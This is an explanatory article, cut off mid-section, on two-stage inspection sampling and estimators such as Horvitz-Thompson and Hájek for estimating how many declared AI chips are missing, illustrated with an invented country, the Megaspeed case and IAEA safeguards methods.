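# Estimating how many AI chips are missing from a two-stage inspection sample

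## What counts as a missing chip and what the sample has to estimate

Two-stage inspection sampling estimates how many AI chips on a country's declared list are missing when inspectors cannot check all of them. Inspectors pick sites at random, pick chips at random within those sites, look for those chips, and scale up what they find to the whole list. The method comes from survey statistics, and nuclear safeguards, financial auditing and animal-disease surveys use similar designs. No published inspection of AI chips has used it so far, so any worked example has to be invented.

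Interest in such counts comes mostly from US export controls. The US Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later, but chips have kept reaching China through other countries. Counts could also help verify proposed international agreements on AI, which might cap the number of chips a country may hold or require that chips stay in registered data centers. Such rules give little assurance unless outsiders can confirm that the registered chips are where they should be, and a physical count is the most direct way to do that.

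### Discrepancies, missing chips and diverted chips

An accelerator, or AI chip, such as Nvidia's H100, is a data-center processor built to train and run AI models. Most accelerators are graphics processing units (GPUs), which were first designed to draw images, and journalists use "GPU" and "AI chip" more or less interchangeably.

A declared inventory lists the serial numbers of the chips that a country or operator says it holds, and the sites where it holds them. In its simplest form, each line gives one chip's serial number, model and site on a stated date. The date matters because chips move, so inspectors who compare a January list with the racks in June will find gaps that don't indicate missing chips.

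A discrepancy is a sampled chip that is on the list but that nobody can produce and identify at the inspection. A missing chip is a listed chip that is not at its listed site, whatever the reason. A diverted chip is a missing chip that someone deliberately moved to a forbidden place or user. The differences are easiest to see in ordinary cases:

| What happened to the listed chip | Discrepancy if sampled? | Missing? | Diverted? |
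|---|---|---|---|
| The operator sent it to the manufacturer for repair | Yes | Yes | No |
| It is on a truck between two declared sites | Yes | Yes | No |
| It is in its rack, but a clerk mistyped its serial number on the list | Yes | No | No |
| The operator secretly sold it to a forbidden buyer | Yes | Yes | Yes |

On the day of the visit, all four look the same, with a serial number on the list and no matching chip. Inspectors can tell them apart only by following up, through repair tickets, shipping papers or a second look at the label. They can do this for a handful of discrepancies in a sample, but could hardly do it for every gap in a list of a million chips. To show that a missing chip was diverted, they also need evidence about where it went and whether someone meant it to go there.

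Sometimes that evidence turns up where the chips ended up. TechSpot's *Gigabyte says server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai was shipped* (2026) reports that Gigabyte, which builds servers around Nvidia's processors, said it had shipped the server to Malaysia. If a Malaysian operator still had those chips on a declared list, they would count as missing there, and also as diverted if someone had moved them to Shanghai on purpose. If no operator had ever listed them, they would be neither, because both terms apply only to listed chips.

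### The quantity to estimate

Number the listed chips from 1 to N. For chip i, let yᵢ be 1 if the chip is missing and 0 if it is present. The target is the sum over the whole list:

T = y₁ + y₂ + … + y_N

T is a fixed but unknown number on the reference date. Inspectors with unlimited time could find it by looking for every chip. The only randomness in the method comes from choosing which chips to look for. Statisticians call an estimate based only on this randomness "design-based", meaning that it does not depend on a theory of how chips go missing or who would take them.

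For each sampled chip, inspectors observe whether there is a discrepancy, which is close to yᵢ but may differ from it. A mistyped serial number makes a present chip count as missing (1 instead of 0) until someone resolves it, and a convincing dummy server makes a missing chip count as present (0 instead of 1). The arithmetic is simplest if inspectors make neither mistake and so observe the true yᵢ for every sampled chip.

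T also counts every chip equally, however powerful it is. Much writing on smuggling instead measures computing capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that could perform as many 8-bit operations per second. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, converts six of Nvidia's older A100 chips into 1.9 H100-equivalents and 50,000 mostly newer chips into about 111,000. Two countries with the same number of missing chips could therefore be missing very different amounts of computing power. An inspectorate that cares about computing power can replace the 1 in the sum with each chip's value in H100-equivalents without changing the rest of the method, but it has to choose which unit to use before it reports a figure.

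### Why known cases do not give a total

Instead of sampling, one can collect known cases and scale them up, as Epoch AI did with some care for chips smuggled into China through the end of 2025. Its median estimate is 660,000 H100-equivalents, which would be roughly a third of all the AI computing power in China. The 90 percent interval runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million, so smuggling could be a secondary source of China's AI computing power or the source of most of it.

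Much of that width comes from an assumed detection rate, the share of diversion that has come to light. Epoch AI's researchers blended two estimates. For the first, they gathered public allegations of diverted or missing chips from indictments and journalism, which came to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. They discounted these for allegations that may be false and for chips that may never have arrived, then scaled the result up using the detection rate. They put this rate at a median of about 25 percent, with a 90 percent range of 10 to 80 percent in the main text and 10 to 60 percent in a note. Nobody has measured the rate, so the researchers relied partly on detection figures for tax evasion (25 percent) and corporate fraud (33 percent), reasoning that a smuggler who is caught once, like a fraudster, tends to give away earlier deals too.

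The estimated total depends heavily on this rate. Suppose 100,000 smuggled chips have been detected. The total is 1,000,000 if one in ten is detected and 125,000 if eight in ten are, an eightfold difference. Epoch AI's interval for this first estimate runs from 180,000 to 1.6 million, a factor of about nine, so the detection rate alone could account for most of that range. More indictments would add to the known cases but would not establish what share of the total they make up.

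The second estimate starts from the Chinese resale market and multiplies the number of vendors by the chips each one sells in a year. It doesn't depend on the detection rate for diversion, but its own inputs are very uncertain. For 2024 the researchers assumed between 38 and 150 vendors, each generally selling between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. This gives a median of about 700,000 H100-equivalents and an interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million. Combining the two estimates narrows the range somewhat. Even so, Epoch AI calls the amount of smuggling that never surfaces "a big driver" of the final spread and says there isn't enough evidence to tell whether the rate is nearer 10 percent or 80.

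Counts that aren't scaled up avoid the assumption, but they give only a lower bound. C4ADS (2026), a US nonprofit that investigates illicit networks through public records, found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026. It also found 50 export shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that had gone through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China. Its analysts counted only chips explicitly mentioned in the documents, and they write that the findings "almost certainly understate the true volume of diverted chips."

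With a probability sample, inspectors do not have to guess the detection rate. They set each listed chip's chance of selection before the draw, and every chip's chance is greater than zero. If each chip at a certain kind of site has a 1 in 400 chance of being checked, each missing chip found there represents an estimated 400 missing chips on the list, and the estimate needs no analogy with tax evasion. Inspections that follow tips may well be a better way to catch smugglers, but nobody knows what chance an untipped site had of being visited, so nobody can say how many missing chips elsewhere each find represents.

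The tradeoff is that T covers only the chips on one declared list on one date, whereas Epoch AI's figure covers the chips that smugglers brought into China by any route during 2024 and 2025. T excludes chips that never appeared on a list.

### The gap at Megaspeed

The dispute over Megaspeed's missing chips shows what a physical count can settle without sampling. Megaspeed is a Singapore company that rents out Nvidia chips from data centers in Southeast Asia. In December 2025, Bloomberg compared the company's imports with the hardware at its sites. According to the summary in Thairath Online's *Who is Megaspeed?* (2025), customs data from Malaysia and Indonesia showed imports of at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, between the company's founding in 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia had inspected Megaspeed's sites and, according to a passage of Bloomberg's report quoted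 by Epoch AI, had catalogued servers and racks "equivalent to some 86,000 GPUs." The gap is about 50,000 chips, or 37 percent of the imports.

Both figures are attempts at a full count, one of chips arriving and one of machines in place, so the gap of 50,000 has no sampling error and needs no scaling up. But it includes the errors in both counts. Hardware in a warehouse that Nvidia had not yet visited would widen the gap, and so would chips that landed after the cataloguing. The word "equivalent" also matters because, if the cataloguers counted racks and multiplied by the number of GPUs a full rack holds, they would have missed any empty slots. Tom's Hardware's *Former Chinese gaming company with China govt ties accused of smuggling* points out that single accelerators become much harder to trace once they travel inside complete servers. A declared inventory with one line per chip, and inspectors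 who ask for serial numbers, would solve that problem.

Later reporting has not resolved the gap. *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Nvidia told Bloomberg in December 2025 that it had found the missing hardware when it checked more warehouses, but gave no number of chips. Nvidia had also told Washington that it had visited eight data-center operators, two of which said they held nothing belonging to Megaspeed. Stanciuc also reports that Nvidia gave US officials a count of the chips it sold to Megaspeed through hardware partners, and that Bloomberg found this count 50,000 short. The figure's resemblance to the first gap may be a coincidence. It is the difference between two sets of sales figures, neither based on counting machines, so it would be a mistake to add it to the first gap or to assume that the two are the same.

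Whether anyone diverted the chips is a separate question. According to Thairath Online, Nvidia says its checks found no diversion, Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Bloomberg reported no clear evidence of illegal transfers to China. To account for this uncertainty, Epoch AI's simulations vary the number of Megaspeed chips diverted to China from 0 to 50,000, which seems about right given that the unaccounted-for chips have no known destination.

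The US government has since acted on the suspicion. Commerce officials checked how Megaspeed was using its GPUs at the company's sites, and the Justice Department is leading a criminal investigation, according to TechPowerUp's *U.S. Departments of Commerce and Justice Issue Rare Joint-Statement*. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reports that Malaysia is looking into whether a Megaspeed subsidiary sent imported hardware on to other countries. On November 23, 2026, the Commerce Department put Megaspeed on its Entity List, a trade blacklist that bars it from buying US-made chips without a license (Revell, 2026, *Trump admin adds Megaspeed to Commerce Department trade blacklist after Nvidia scandal*). The passage of the rule quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) cites a "significant risk" of diversion but does not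 state that diversion took place.

Megaspeed has promised its own count. Cheong (2026), in *Megaspeed has hired a US law firm to review export control compliance*, reports a company statement of November 12 that a US law firm would carry out a comprehensive inventory of Megaspeed's GPUs and independently verify its compliance practices. CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026) uses the phrase "comprehensive census", and census is the correct statistical term for an attempt to check every unit. The announcement described future work and gave no figures. A census is reasonable for one company with roughly 100,000 chips in a limited number of buildings, but most inspectorates would have to sample if there were ten times as many chips spread over hundreds of sites.

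### Drawing sites first, then chips

A two-stage sample is a random sample of sites followed by a random sample of chips within each chosen site. Inspectors usually first sort the sites into groups called strata, most often by size, and draw a separate sample from each. This lets them sample a campus with a tenth of the country's chips differently from a server room with a thousandth.

The inclusion probability of a chip is the chance, fixed before the draw, that it enters the sample. Under this design two things have to happen. The draw has to pick the chip's site, and then it has to pick the chip from among the others at that site. If inspectors draw a of the A sites in a stratum, and then b of the B chips at each chosen site, giving every site and every chip an equal chance, the inclusion probability is

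π = (a / A) × (b / B)

The weight is one divided by this probability, w = 1/π. Each sampled chip represents w listed chips, including itself. These values hold only if a random number generator makes both choices. If an inspector checks the racks nearest the door, or an operator offers a choice of convenient aisles, nobody can calculate the probability that most chips had of being selected.

Readers from auditing or quality control will know "two-stage" in a different sense. ISO 28596, *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2022), uses the term for a plan in which the inspector takes a second sample only if the first is inconclusive. ISO also calls this "double" sampling, which is less confusing. The inspector accepts the batch if the first sample has no faulty items and rejects it if the number of faulty items reaches a set limit. If the number falls in between, the inspector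 takes a second sample and judges the two together. Both samples come from the same batch, so the inspector does not choose sites first. The plan is also designed to decide only whether the share of faulty items exceeds a tolerance, while a chip inspectorate wants to know how many chips are missing.

### An invented country and its sampling plan

A hypothetical country declares 1,000,000 accelerators at 244 sites. Four are large campuses with 100,000 chips each, 40 are mid-sized sites with 10,000 each, and 200 are small sites with 1,000 each. Real sites come in every size, so their weights would differ from site to site, but round numbers make the arithmetic easier to follow.

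The inspectors can make 24 visits. They go to all four campuses, because a single campus can hold a tenth of the country's chips, and if campuses were sampled at random, the estimate would vary widely depending on whether that one was picked. They use the other 20 visits for ten mid-sized sites and ten small ones, chosen at random within each group.

| | Campuses | Mid-sized sites | Small sites | Total |
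|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sites on the list | 4 | 40 | 200 | 244 |
| Chips per site | 100,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | |
| Chips on the list | 400,000 | 400,000 | 200,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Sites visited | 4 | 10 | 10 | 24 |
| Chips checked per visit | 500 | 200 | 50 | |
| Chips checked | 2,000 | 2,000 | 500 | 4,500 |
| Chance that a given site is visited | 1 | 1/4 | 1/20 | |
| Chance that a given chip is checked, if its site is visited | 1/200 | 1/50 | 1/20 | |
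| Inclusion probability of a chip | 1/200 | 1/200 | 1/400 | |
| Weight | 200 | 200 | 400 | |

For example, a small site has a 10/200 chance of being visited, and each chip there has a 50/1,000 chance of being selected during a visit. The product is 1/400, so each chip that inspectors check at a small site stands for 400 on the list. The weights of all the checked chips should add up to the declared total, which is a good way to catch mistakes. Here, 2,000 × 200 + 2,000 × 200 + 500 × 400 = 1,000,000.

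Checked chips at campuses and mid-sized sites both have a weight of 200. At a campus, inspectors check 500 of 100,000 chips, which gives the full factor of 200. They visit only one in four mid-sized sites, which gives a factor of 4, and check 200 of the 10,000 chips at each, which gives a factor of 50. A discrepancy adds the same amount to the national estimate in either place, but the uncertainty differs because inspectors visit every campus and only a quarter of the mid-sized sites.

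Drawing the 4,500 chips directly from the national list would be simpler in theory. Each small site would have an average of 4.5 chips in the sample, and only about 1 small site in 90 would have none. But inspectors would have to travel to roughly 242 of the 244 sites, in many cases to check only a handful of chips. Two-stage sampling cuts the travel by a factor of ten for the same number of chip checks, but the sampled chips are then clustered at fewer sites. If most of the missing chips are also from a few sites, the estimate depends heavily on whether the draw includes those sites.

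The plan leaves 30 mid-sized and 190 small sites unvisited. Together they list 490,000 chips, nearly half the country's total. The inspectors will base any conclusions about those chips on the 2,500 they check at 20 other sites.

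## Scaling sampled discrepancies up to a national total

Once the inspectors in the invented country have made their 24 visits, they have a short list of sampled chips that nobody could produce. They need a rule that turns this list into an estimate of T, the number of missing chips in the whole declared inventory. The standard rule is the Horvitz-Thompson estimator, which the statisticians Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson published in 1952. It multiplies each sampled discrepancy by its weight and adds up the results:

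T̂ = Σ yᵢ / πᵢ = Σ wᵢyᵢ, summing over the sampled chips

The hat marks an estimate, and the other symbols keep their earlier meanings.

### Why the estimator is unbiased

An estimator is unbiased if its average over all the samples that the draw could have produced equals the true total. To prove this for the Horvitz-Thompson estimator, let Sᵢ be 1 if chip i enters the sample and 0 if it does not. The sum can then run over all N listed chips, because the unsampled ones contribute nothing:

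T̂ = S₁y₁/π₁ + S₂y₂/π₂ + … + S_N y_N/π_N

The y's and π's are fixed numbers, so only the S's vary from draw to draw. Sᵢ equals 1 with probability πᵢ and 0 otherwise, so its average is πᵢ. Putting the averages in gives

E[T̂] = π₁y₁/π₁ + π₂y₂/π₂ + … + π_N y_N/π_N = y₁ + y₂ + … + y_N = T

The proof holds regardless of where the missing chips are or why they went missing. It also holds when chips are not selected independently, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages even when the terms are related. Clustering the sample at 24 sites therefore doesn't bias the estimates, though it makes them scatter more widely around T.

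An unbiased estimator can still be far from the true total in every sample. A rule that gave zero half the time and 2T the other half would also be unbiased, but every estimate would be off by T.

### Two stages and the estimate of 2,400

In a two-stage sample, the inspectors first estimate the number of missing chips at each site they visited. They then divide each site's figure by the chance that they would visit it, as the textbook chapter *Multistage sampling* sets out. If site j lists Bⱼ chips and the inspectors check bⱼ of them and find dⱼ discrepancies, the site's estimated total is

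t̂ⱼ = (Bⱼ / bⱼ) × dⱼ

and the national estimate is the sum of t̂ⱼ/πⱼ over the visited sites, where πⱼ is the site's chance of a visit. The proof works in two steps. Averaged over the possible draws of chips at a given site, t̂ⱼ equals the site's true total. Averaged over the possible draws of sites, the sum of those true totals, each divided by πⱼ, equals T.

Suppose that the inspectors find ten missing chips at four sites and misread none (a later section deals with misread chips).

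| Visited site | Discrepancies | Estimated missing at that site | Chance of a visit | Contribution to the national estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One campus | 1 of 500 checked | 200 | 1 | 200 |
| Mid-sized site A | 6 of 200 | 300 | 1/4 | 1,200 |
| Mid-sized site B | 1 of 200 | 50 | 1/4 | 200 |
| One small site | 2 of 50 | 40 | 1/20 | 800 |
| The other 20 visited sites | 0 | 0 | | 0 |
| Total | 10 of 4,500 | 590 | | 2,400 |

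The estimate is 2,400 missing chips, or 0.24 percent of the declared inventory. Adding up the weights gives the same total, with 8 × 200 from the campus and mid-sized sites and 2 × 400 from the small one.

Of the estimated 2,400 missing chips, only 590 are at sites the inspectors visited. The other 1,810, three quarters of the total, are an inference about the 220 sites they did not visit. Mid-sized site A accounts for half of the estimate. If the draw had picked a site with nothing missing instead of A, the inspectors would have reported 1,200 using the same method. The next section works out the standard error, which measures this kind of variation.

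### What happens without weights

A simpler calculation ignores the weights. Ten of 4,500 sampled chips were missing, and the same share of a million chips is about 2,220. That is close to the weighted estimate here, but the unweighted estimate has a bias that the weighted one lacks.

Small sites hold 20 percent of the listed chips but supplied only 11 percent of the sample (500 of 4,500). Each sampled chip should have a weight of 400 if it came from a small site and 200 if it came from a campus or mid-sized site. The unweighted calculation gives every chip a weight of about 222, which is 44 percent too low for small sites and 11 percent too high for the others. In the example, this makes the estimate 356 too low for small sites and 178 too high for the others, so the total is 178 too low.

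The gap between the weighted and unweighted estimates could easily be wider. If all ten discrepancies had come from small sites, the weighted estimate would be 4,000 and the unweighted one would still be about 2,220. The unweighted estimate is right on average only if chips go missing at the same rate at small sites as elsewhere. But an operator who knows that inspectors visit one in 20 small sites has a reason to take chips from those sites.

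Ignoring the weights makes the estimate less variable. Datta and Polson (2026), in *Inverse Probability Weighting*, simulated samples in which the chance of observing a unit ranged from 1 to 99 percent. When that chance was unrelated to the outcome, a Bayesian estimator that is close to the plain sample share did best. In one setting its mean squared error was about an eighth of Horvitz-Thompson's. When the outcome depended partly on the chance of observation, the same estimator came out too high. Inspectors can't know in advance that missing chips are unrelated to the chance of inspection, so if they ignored the weights to reduce variance, they would be relying on an assumption they can't defend.

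### A known chance for every listed chip

The proof works only if every listed chip has a known chance of selection above zero, as it does under the invented country's plan. Brewer (2014), in *Three controversies in the history of survey sampling*, defines probability sampling by these two conditions. If some chips have no chance of selection, perhaps because inspectors never check the top shelves, their terms drop out of the proof, and the average estimate equals T minus the number of chips missing from those shelves. According to the statistics volume of the International Atomic Energy Agency's safeguards manual (IAEA 1982), if inspectors select only easily accessible items, a diverter will falsify only the ones that are hard to reach.

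Scaling up from sites that inspectors picked on suspicion can give an estimate far above or below the true total. Suppose that ten of the 200 small sites are missing 100 chips each and the other 190 are complete, so small sites are missing 1,000 chips in all. The inspectors have accurate tips and spend their ten small-site visits on those ten sites. Checking 50 chips at each, they find about 50 discrepancies. If they apply the weight of 400 from the random design, they report about 20,000 missing chips, twenty times the true number. If only half the tips are good, they report about 10,000. If operators have guessed which sites look suspicious and keep those complete, the inspectors report zero. They can't tell from the inspection results alone which of these has happened.

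Inspectors can still use their tips by putting the ten suspected sites into a separate stratum and visiting all of them, as they do with the campuses. Each site's chance of a visit is then 1, so a sampled chip there has a weight of 1,000/50 = 20, and the 50 discrepancies give the correct estimate of 1,000. The inspectors need a separate random draw for the other 190 small sites. If they can make ten more visits, each chip they check there has a weight of 19 × 20 = 380. They must fix the list of suspected sites before the draw, because moving a site into the suspect stratum after finding a discrepancy there would change the weight of its sampled chips from 400 to 20.

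Hand-picking sites that look typical is no safer. Brewer recounts how the statisticians Gini and Galvani chose 29 of Italy's 214 districts to match the national averages on seven variables. Jerzy Neyman showed in 1934 that these districts differed substantially from the rest of Italy on other important variables. A set of data centers could likewise match the national list on size, age and owner but have unusually many or few missing chips.

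### Draws with replacement: the Hansen-Hurwitz estimator

The plan for the invented country never visits the same site twice. Some designs put each site back after drawing it, so that it can come up again, mainly because this simplifies the mathematics. The usual estimator for such designs is named after Morris Hansen and William Hurwitz. If pⱼ is the chance that any single draw picks site j, and there are n draws, it is

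T̂ = (1/n) × Σ t̂ⱼ / pⱼ, summing over the draws

A site that comes up twice counts twice. Each draw on its own gives an unbiased estimate of T, and the formula averages them.

The estimator is simplest when a site's chance of selection is proportional to its size. *Two-stage cluster random sampling*, a textbook chapter on surveying soils, describes an easy way to arrange this: pick one unit at random from the complete list, go to the cluster that contains it, and repeat. For chips, that means drawing a serial number at random and visiting the site that lists it. Because pⱼ is then the site's share of all listed chips, the formula reduces to the number of listed chips times the average share of chips missing across visits.

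Suppose the inspectors had chosen their 20 visits outside the campuses in this way, from the 600,000 chips at mid-sized and small sites. If they found 3 percent missing at one site, 0.5 percent at another, 4 percent at a third and nothing in the other 17 visits, the average share missing would be 0.375 percent. The estimate for these sites would be 600,000 × 0.00375 = 2,250 missing chips.

The Horvitz-Thompson estimator also works when sites are sampled with replacement, counting each distinct site once however often it is drawn. *Unequal Probability Sampling*, from Penn State's course notes, compares it with Hansen-Hurwitz on a population small enough to list every possible sample. Three farms produce 11, 6 and 25 units of wheat, 42 in all. Each of two draws selects one farm, with probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5, and the same farm can be drawn twice. Both estimators average exactly 42.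 But the variance is 34.67 for Hansen-Hurwitz and 146.46 for Horvitz-Thompson, so their typical errors are about 6 and 12 units.

Hansen-Hurwitz does better here because the selection chances roughly follow the harvests, so each draw gives a similar figure (36.7, 30 or 50). Horvitz-Thompson does worse because it counts a repeated farm only once, so when the largest farm is drawn twice, the estimate is only 33.3. Penn State does not name either estimator as better in general. For chip inspections, the repeats themselves matter more, because a second trip to a site gives inspectors no information about the sites they haven't seen. With only 24 visits, drawing without replacement and using Horvitz-Thompson seems the better choice.

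### Using the declared total: the Hájek estimator

Inspectors know how many chips are on the list. The Hájek estimator, named after the Czech statistician Jaroslav Hájek, uses this to correct for samples that happen to include too many large sites or too many small ones:

T̂ = N × (Σ wᵢyᵢ) / (Σ wᵢ)

The numerator is the Horvitz-Thompson estimate. The denominator is the sum of the weights, which is the same sample's estimate of N, the number of listed chips. If the weights add up to 10 percent more than the declared total, the sample probably contains too many large sites, and dividing by the sum scales the answer down. Statisticians also call this ratio a ratio estimator.

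In the invented country, the correction doesn't change the estimate. All the sites in a stratum are the same size, so the weights add up to exactly 1,000,000 whichever sites are drawn, and the Hájek estimate is also 2,400.

The two estimators diverge when sites differ in size. In a separate example, four sites, A to D, list 4,000, 2,000, 1,000 and 1,000 chips. Inspectors pick two at random and check every chip there, so there is no second-stage sampling. In one scenario, losses are roughly proportional to site size, with 80, 40, 10 and 20 chips missing. In the other, all 150 missing chips are from site D. The table gives the estimates for every possible pair of sites.

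| Sites drawn | Spread-out losses: Horvitz-Thompson | Spread-out losses: Hájek | All losses at D: Horvitz-Thompson | All losses at D: Hájek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 240 | 160 | 0 | 0 |
| A and C | 180 | 144 | 0 | 0 |
| A and D | 200 | 160 | 300 | 240 |
| B and C | 100 | 133 | 0 | 0 |
| B and D | 120 | 160 | 300 | 400 |
| C and D | 60 | 120 | 300 | 600 |
| Average (true total 150) | 150 | 146 | 150 | 207 |
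| Typical error (root mean square) | 62 | 16 | 150 | 238 |

When losses are roughly proportional to site size, Hájek is much better than Horvitz-Thompson. It has a small bias, averaging 146 instead of 150, but its typical error is a quarter as large. When the whole loss is at one small site, Hájek has both a larger bias and a larger typical error. If C and D are drawn, the sample underestimates the total number of chips, so the Hájek formula scales up a loss estimate that was already too high.

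The statistical literature mostly favors the Hájek estimator. *Worth Weighting?* (2017) says that Horvitz-Thompson is unbiased but highly variable, and that Hájek often has the smaller mean squared error. With independent selection, Hájek's bias shrinks in proportion as the expected sample size grows. *Optimal Control Variates for Survey Sampling and Causal Inference* (2026) adds that Hájek usually reduces variance but is not guaranteed to. In the soil survey chapter's example, equal-chance draws picked map squares of unequal size. Horvitz-Thompson estimated average organic matter at 79.0 grams per kilogram, with a standard error of 9.5, and the ratio estimator gave 79.8, with a standard error of 7.7.

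Most of that advice concerns quantities found in every unit, such as income or organic matter. Datta and Polson's simulations suggest that Hájek's advantage shrinks for rarer outcomes. When the average outcome was about 75 percent, Horvitz-Thompson's mean squared error was 4.3 times Hájek's. When it was about 25 percent, the factor fell to 1.6. Missing chips, at a quarter of one percent, are far rarer, so Hájek probably helps little unless losses follow site size. Losses from repairs and clerical errors might, but a theft could happen at a site of any size. Stratifying sites by size already gives most of the benefit without the risk. Either way, the inspectorate has to choose its estimator before the visits, or it will be tempted to pick the answer it prefers.

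### Basu's elephants

The best-known attack on the Horvitz-Thompson estimator is a fable, *The Circus Example* in Basu (1971). A circus owner needs the total weight of 50 elephants but wants to weigh only one. Records from three years earlier show that one elephant, Sambo, was of average weight, and the trainer thinks he still is. The owner plans to weigh Sambo and multiply by 50. The circus statistician objects that a hand-picked sample can't give an unbiased estimate, so they compromise on a random draw in which Sambo has a 99/100 chance of selection and each of the other 49 elephants has a 1/4,900 chance.

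They draw Sambo, and the owner is ready to multiply Sambo's weight by 50. But the statistician explains that the Horvitz-Thompson estimate for the herd is Sambo's weight times 100/99, barely more than the weight of one elephant. The owner asks what would have happened if they had drawn Jumbo, the big elephant. The statistician loses the job after answering that the estimate would have been 4,900 times Jumbo's weight.

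The estimator is nevertheless unbiased. If every elephant weighs 4,000 kilograms, the herd weighs 200,000. The estimate is about 4,040 kilograms with probability 0.99 and 19.6 million with probability 0.01. Neither is close to the herd's weight, but their weighted average, 0.99 × 4,040 + 0.01 × 19,600,000, is 200,000 apart from rounding.

The circus plan does badly because its sampling weights are unrelated to the quantity measured. It makes one ordinary elephant 4,851 times as likely to be selected as any other. Horvitz-Thompson works well when large units have a large chance of selection, so that yᵢ/πᵢ is similar for every unit. If that ratio were exactly the same for every unit, a sample of fixed size would always give the right total.

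Hájek replied in 1971 that the estimator becomes more useful in combination with a ratio. Suppose that each unit has some known quantity Aᵢ, roughly proportional to yᵢ, such as an elephant's weight three years ago. According to Datta and Polson, Hájek proposed

T̂ = (total of all Aᵢ) × (Σ yᵢ/πᵢ) / (Σ Aᵢ/πᵢ)

With one elephant in the sample, its selection probability cancels. The estimate is the herd's old total weight times the ratio of the sampled elephant's present weight to its old weight. If Sambo was exactly average, this gives the owner's answer of 50 times Sambo's present weight. If the draw picks Jumbo, the estimate is still sensible, because the formula compares Jumbo's present weight with Jumbo's own earlier weight. Setting every Aᵢ to 1 gives the estimator of the previous section, which would multiply Jumbo's weight by 50. That is too high, but far less so than multiplying it by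 4,900.

Another reply is that the circus used a bad sampling design. Rodman, in *Forest Inventory*, simulates the opposite case, a forest of 100 stands where a stand's chance of selection rises with its age and area, and so roughly with its timber volume. In samples of 20 stands, the 90 percent confidence interval averaged plus or minus 230 cubic feet per acre, compared with 616 when every stand had the same chance of selection. Both designs used the Horvitz-Thompson estimator, and only the selection chances differed.

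Brewer would combine a model with the Horvitz-Thompson estimator. With a very small sample, a statistician badly needs a model, such as the belief that Sambo is average. As the sample grows, Horvitz-Thompson protects against the model being wrong. This protection matters because a model can be wrong without anyone noticing. Brewer cites 1983 work by Hansen, Madow and Tepping in which a departure from the assumed model that most tests would miss substantially distorted the results.

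Which side of this argument fits a chip inspection depends on whether one counts the sample in chips or in sites. The inspection sampled 4,500 chips, which is a lot, but only 20 sites outside the campuses, and only three of those had discrepancies. By Brewer's reasoning, so few sites would favor using a model, but nobody has a trustworthy model of where a diverter would take chips from, whereas Basu's owner had three-year-old records for every elephant.

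### A small site with a large loss

In the invented country, the counterpart of Jumbo is a small site that has lost most of its chips. Suppose one small site is missing all 1,000 of its chips and no other site is missing any. In 19 draws out of 20, the inspectors don't visit that site and estimate zero. In the remaining draw, they find all 50 sampled chips missing and estimate 50 × 400 = 20,000. The estimates average 1,000, which is correct, but each one is either zero or 20 times too high.

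The same loss at a campus would be much easier to measure. Inspectors would be certain to visit the campus, and with 1 percent of its chips missing, they would expect to find about 5 discrepancies among the 500 chips they check. The estimate would fall between 200 and 1,800 missing chips in about 96 percent of draws.

An estimate of 20,000 missing chips is harder to recognize as absurd than the estimate of 4,900 times Jumbo's weight in Basu's elephant example, because 20,000 is only a tenth of the chips that small sites declare. Hájek's correction doesn't help, because the sites are equal in size and the declared number of chips contains no information about the loss.

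If inspectors always left the site out of the scaling as an outlier, they would estimate zero in every draw, and their average estimate would be too low by the full 1,000. It is better to report the site's own loss, which they can establish by checking all of its chips, and to report the national estimate separately, with a warning that it depends on a single site.

Checking every chip at a site where the sample reveals missing chips is sensible for an investigation, but it can distort the national estimate. Suppose a mid-sized site is missing 50 of its 10,000 chips. A sample of 200 has about a 36 percent chance of including none of the missing chips, which makes the site's estimate zero. When inspectors scale up the sample result as usual, samples that give estimates above 50 offset these zeros. If they instead replace every positive estimate with the true count of 50, the average estimate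 falls to about 32. Inspectors should therefore use the original sample result for the national estimate and the full count for the case file.

Some survey statisticians cap extreme weights. *Improved Horvitz-Thompson estimator in survey sampling* raises the smallest inclusion probabilities to a floor, which makes the estimator biased but can greatly reduce its mean squared error. Capping the weights in the invented country at 200 would cut the small site's contribution from 800 to 400 and the national estimate from 2,400 to 2,000. For a count of missing chips, this bias can only be downward, and it applies where inspectors are least likely to look. That may be acceptable in a survey of farms, but in an inspection an operator could use the cap to work out where a stolen chip would count for only half as much.

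If inspectors have prior information about particular sites, they can use it without giving up unbiasedness. *Fixed-Size Active Statistical Inference* (2026) uses a method known since the 1970s as the generalized difference estimator. The inspectors write down a prediction for every site before the draw, add up the predictions, and then use the weighted sample only to estimate how wrong they were:

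T̂ = Σ fⱼ (all sites) + Σ (t̂ⱼ − fⱼ)/πⱼ (visited sites)

Suppose inspectors had used power records to predict, correctly, that 300 chips were missing at mid-sized site A. Without the prediction, an exact count at A contributes 1,200 to the estimate in one draw out of four and zero in the others. With it, A contributes 300 every time, because the weight of 4 multiplies a prediction error of zero. If the prediction is wrong, the correction term removes the error on average, but a bad enough prediction makes the estimate more variable than it would be with no prediction.

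### How the IAEA extrapolated defects in 1982

Nuclear inspectors have scaled up discrepancies found in samples for decades. A nuclear facility keeps a balance of what came in, what went out and what is in stock, and any gap is called "material unaccounted for". Mistakes in the records of individual items can hide or create such a gap. Method 5.3 in the IAEA manual estimates the combined effect of all the mistakes, including those for items nobody checked.

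For each stratum of items, inspectors compare the facility's recorded value with their own for a random sample and note the differences that count as mistakes. The calculation then has three steps:

1. Take the typical mistake as the midpoint between the smallest and largest differences, x₀ = (L + U)/2.
2. Multiply it by the number of mistakes found, and then by h = (N − n)/n, where the stratum has N items and inspectors checked n of them.
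3. Add up the strata, with a plus sign for material coming in or in the opening inventory and a minus sign for the rest.

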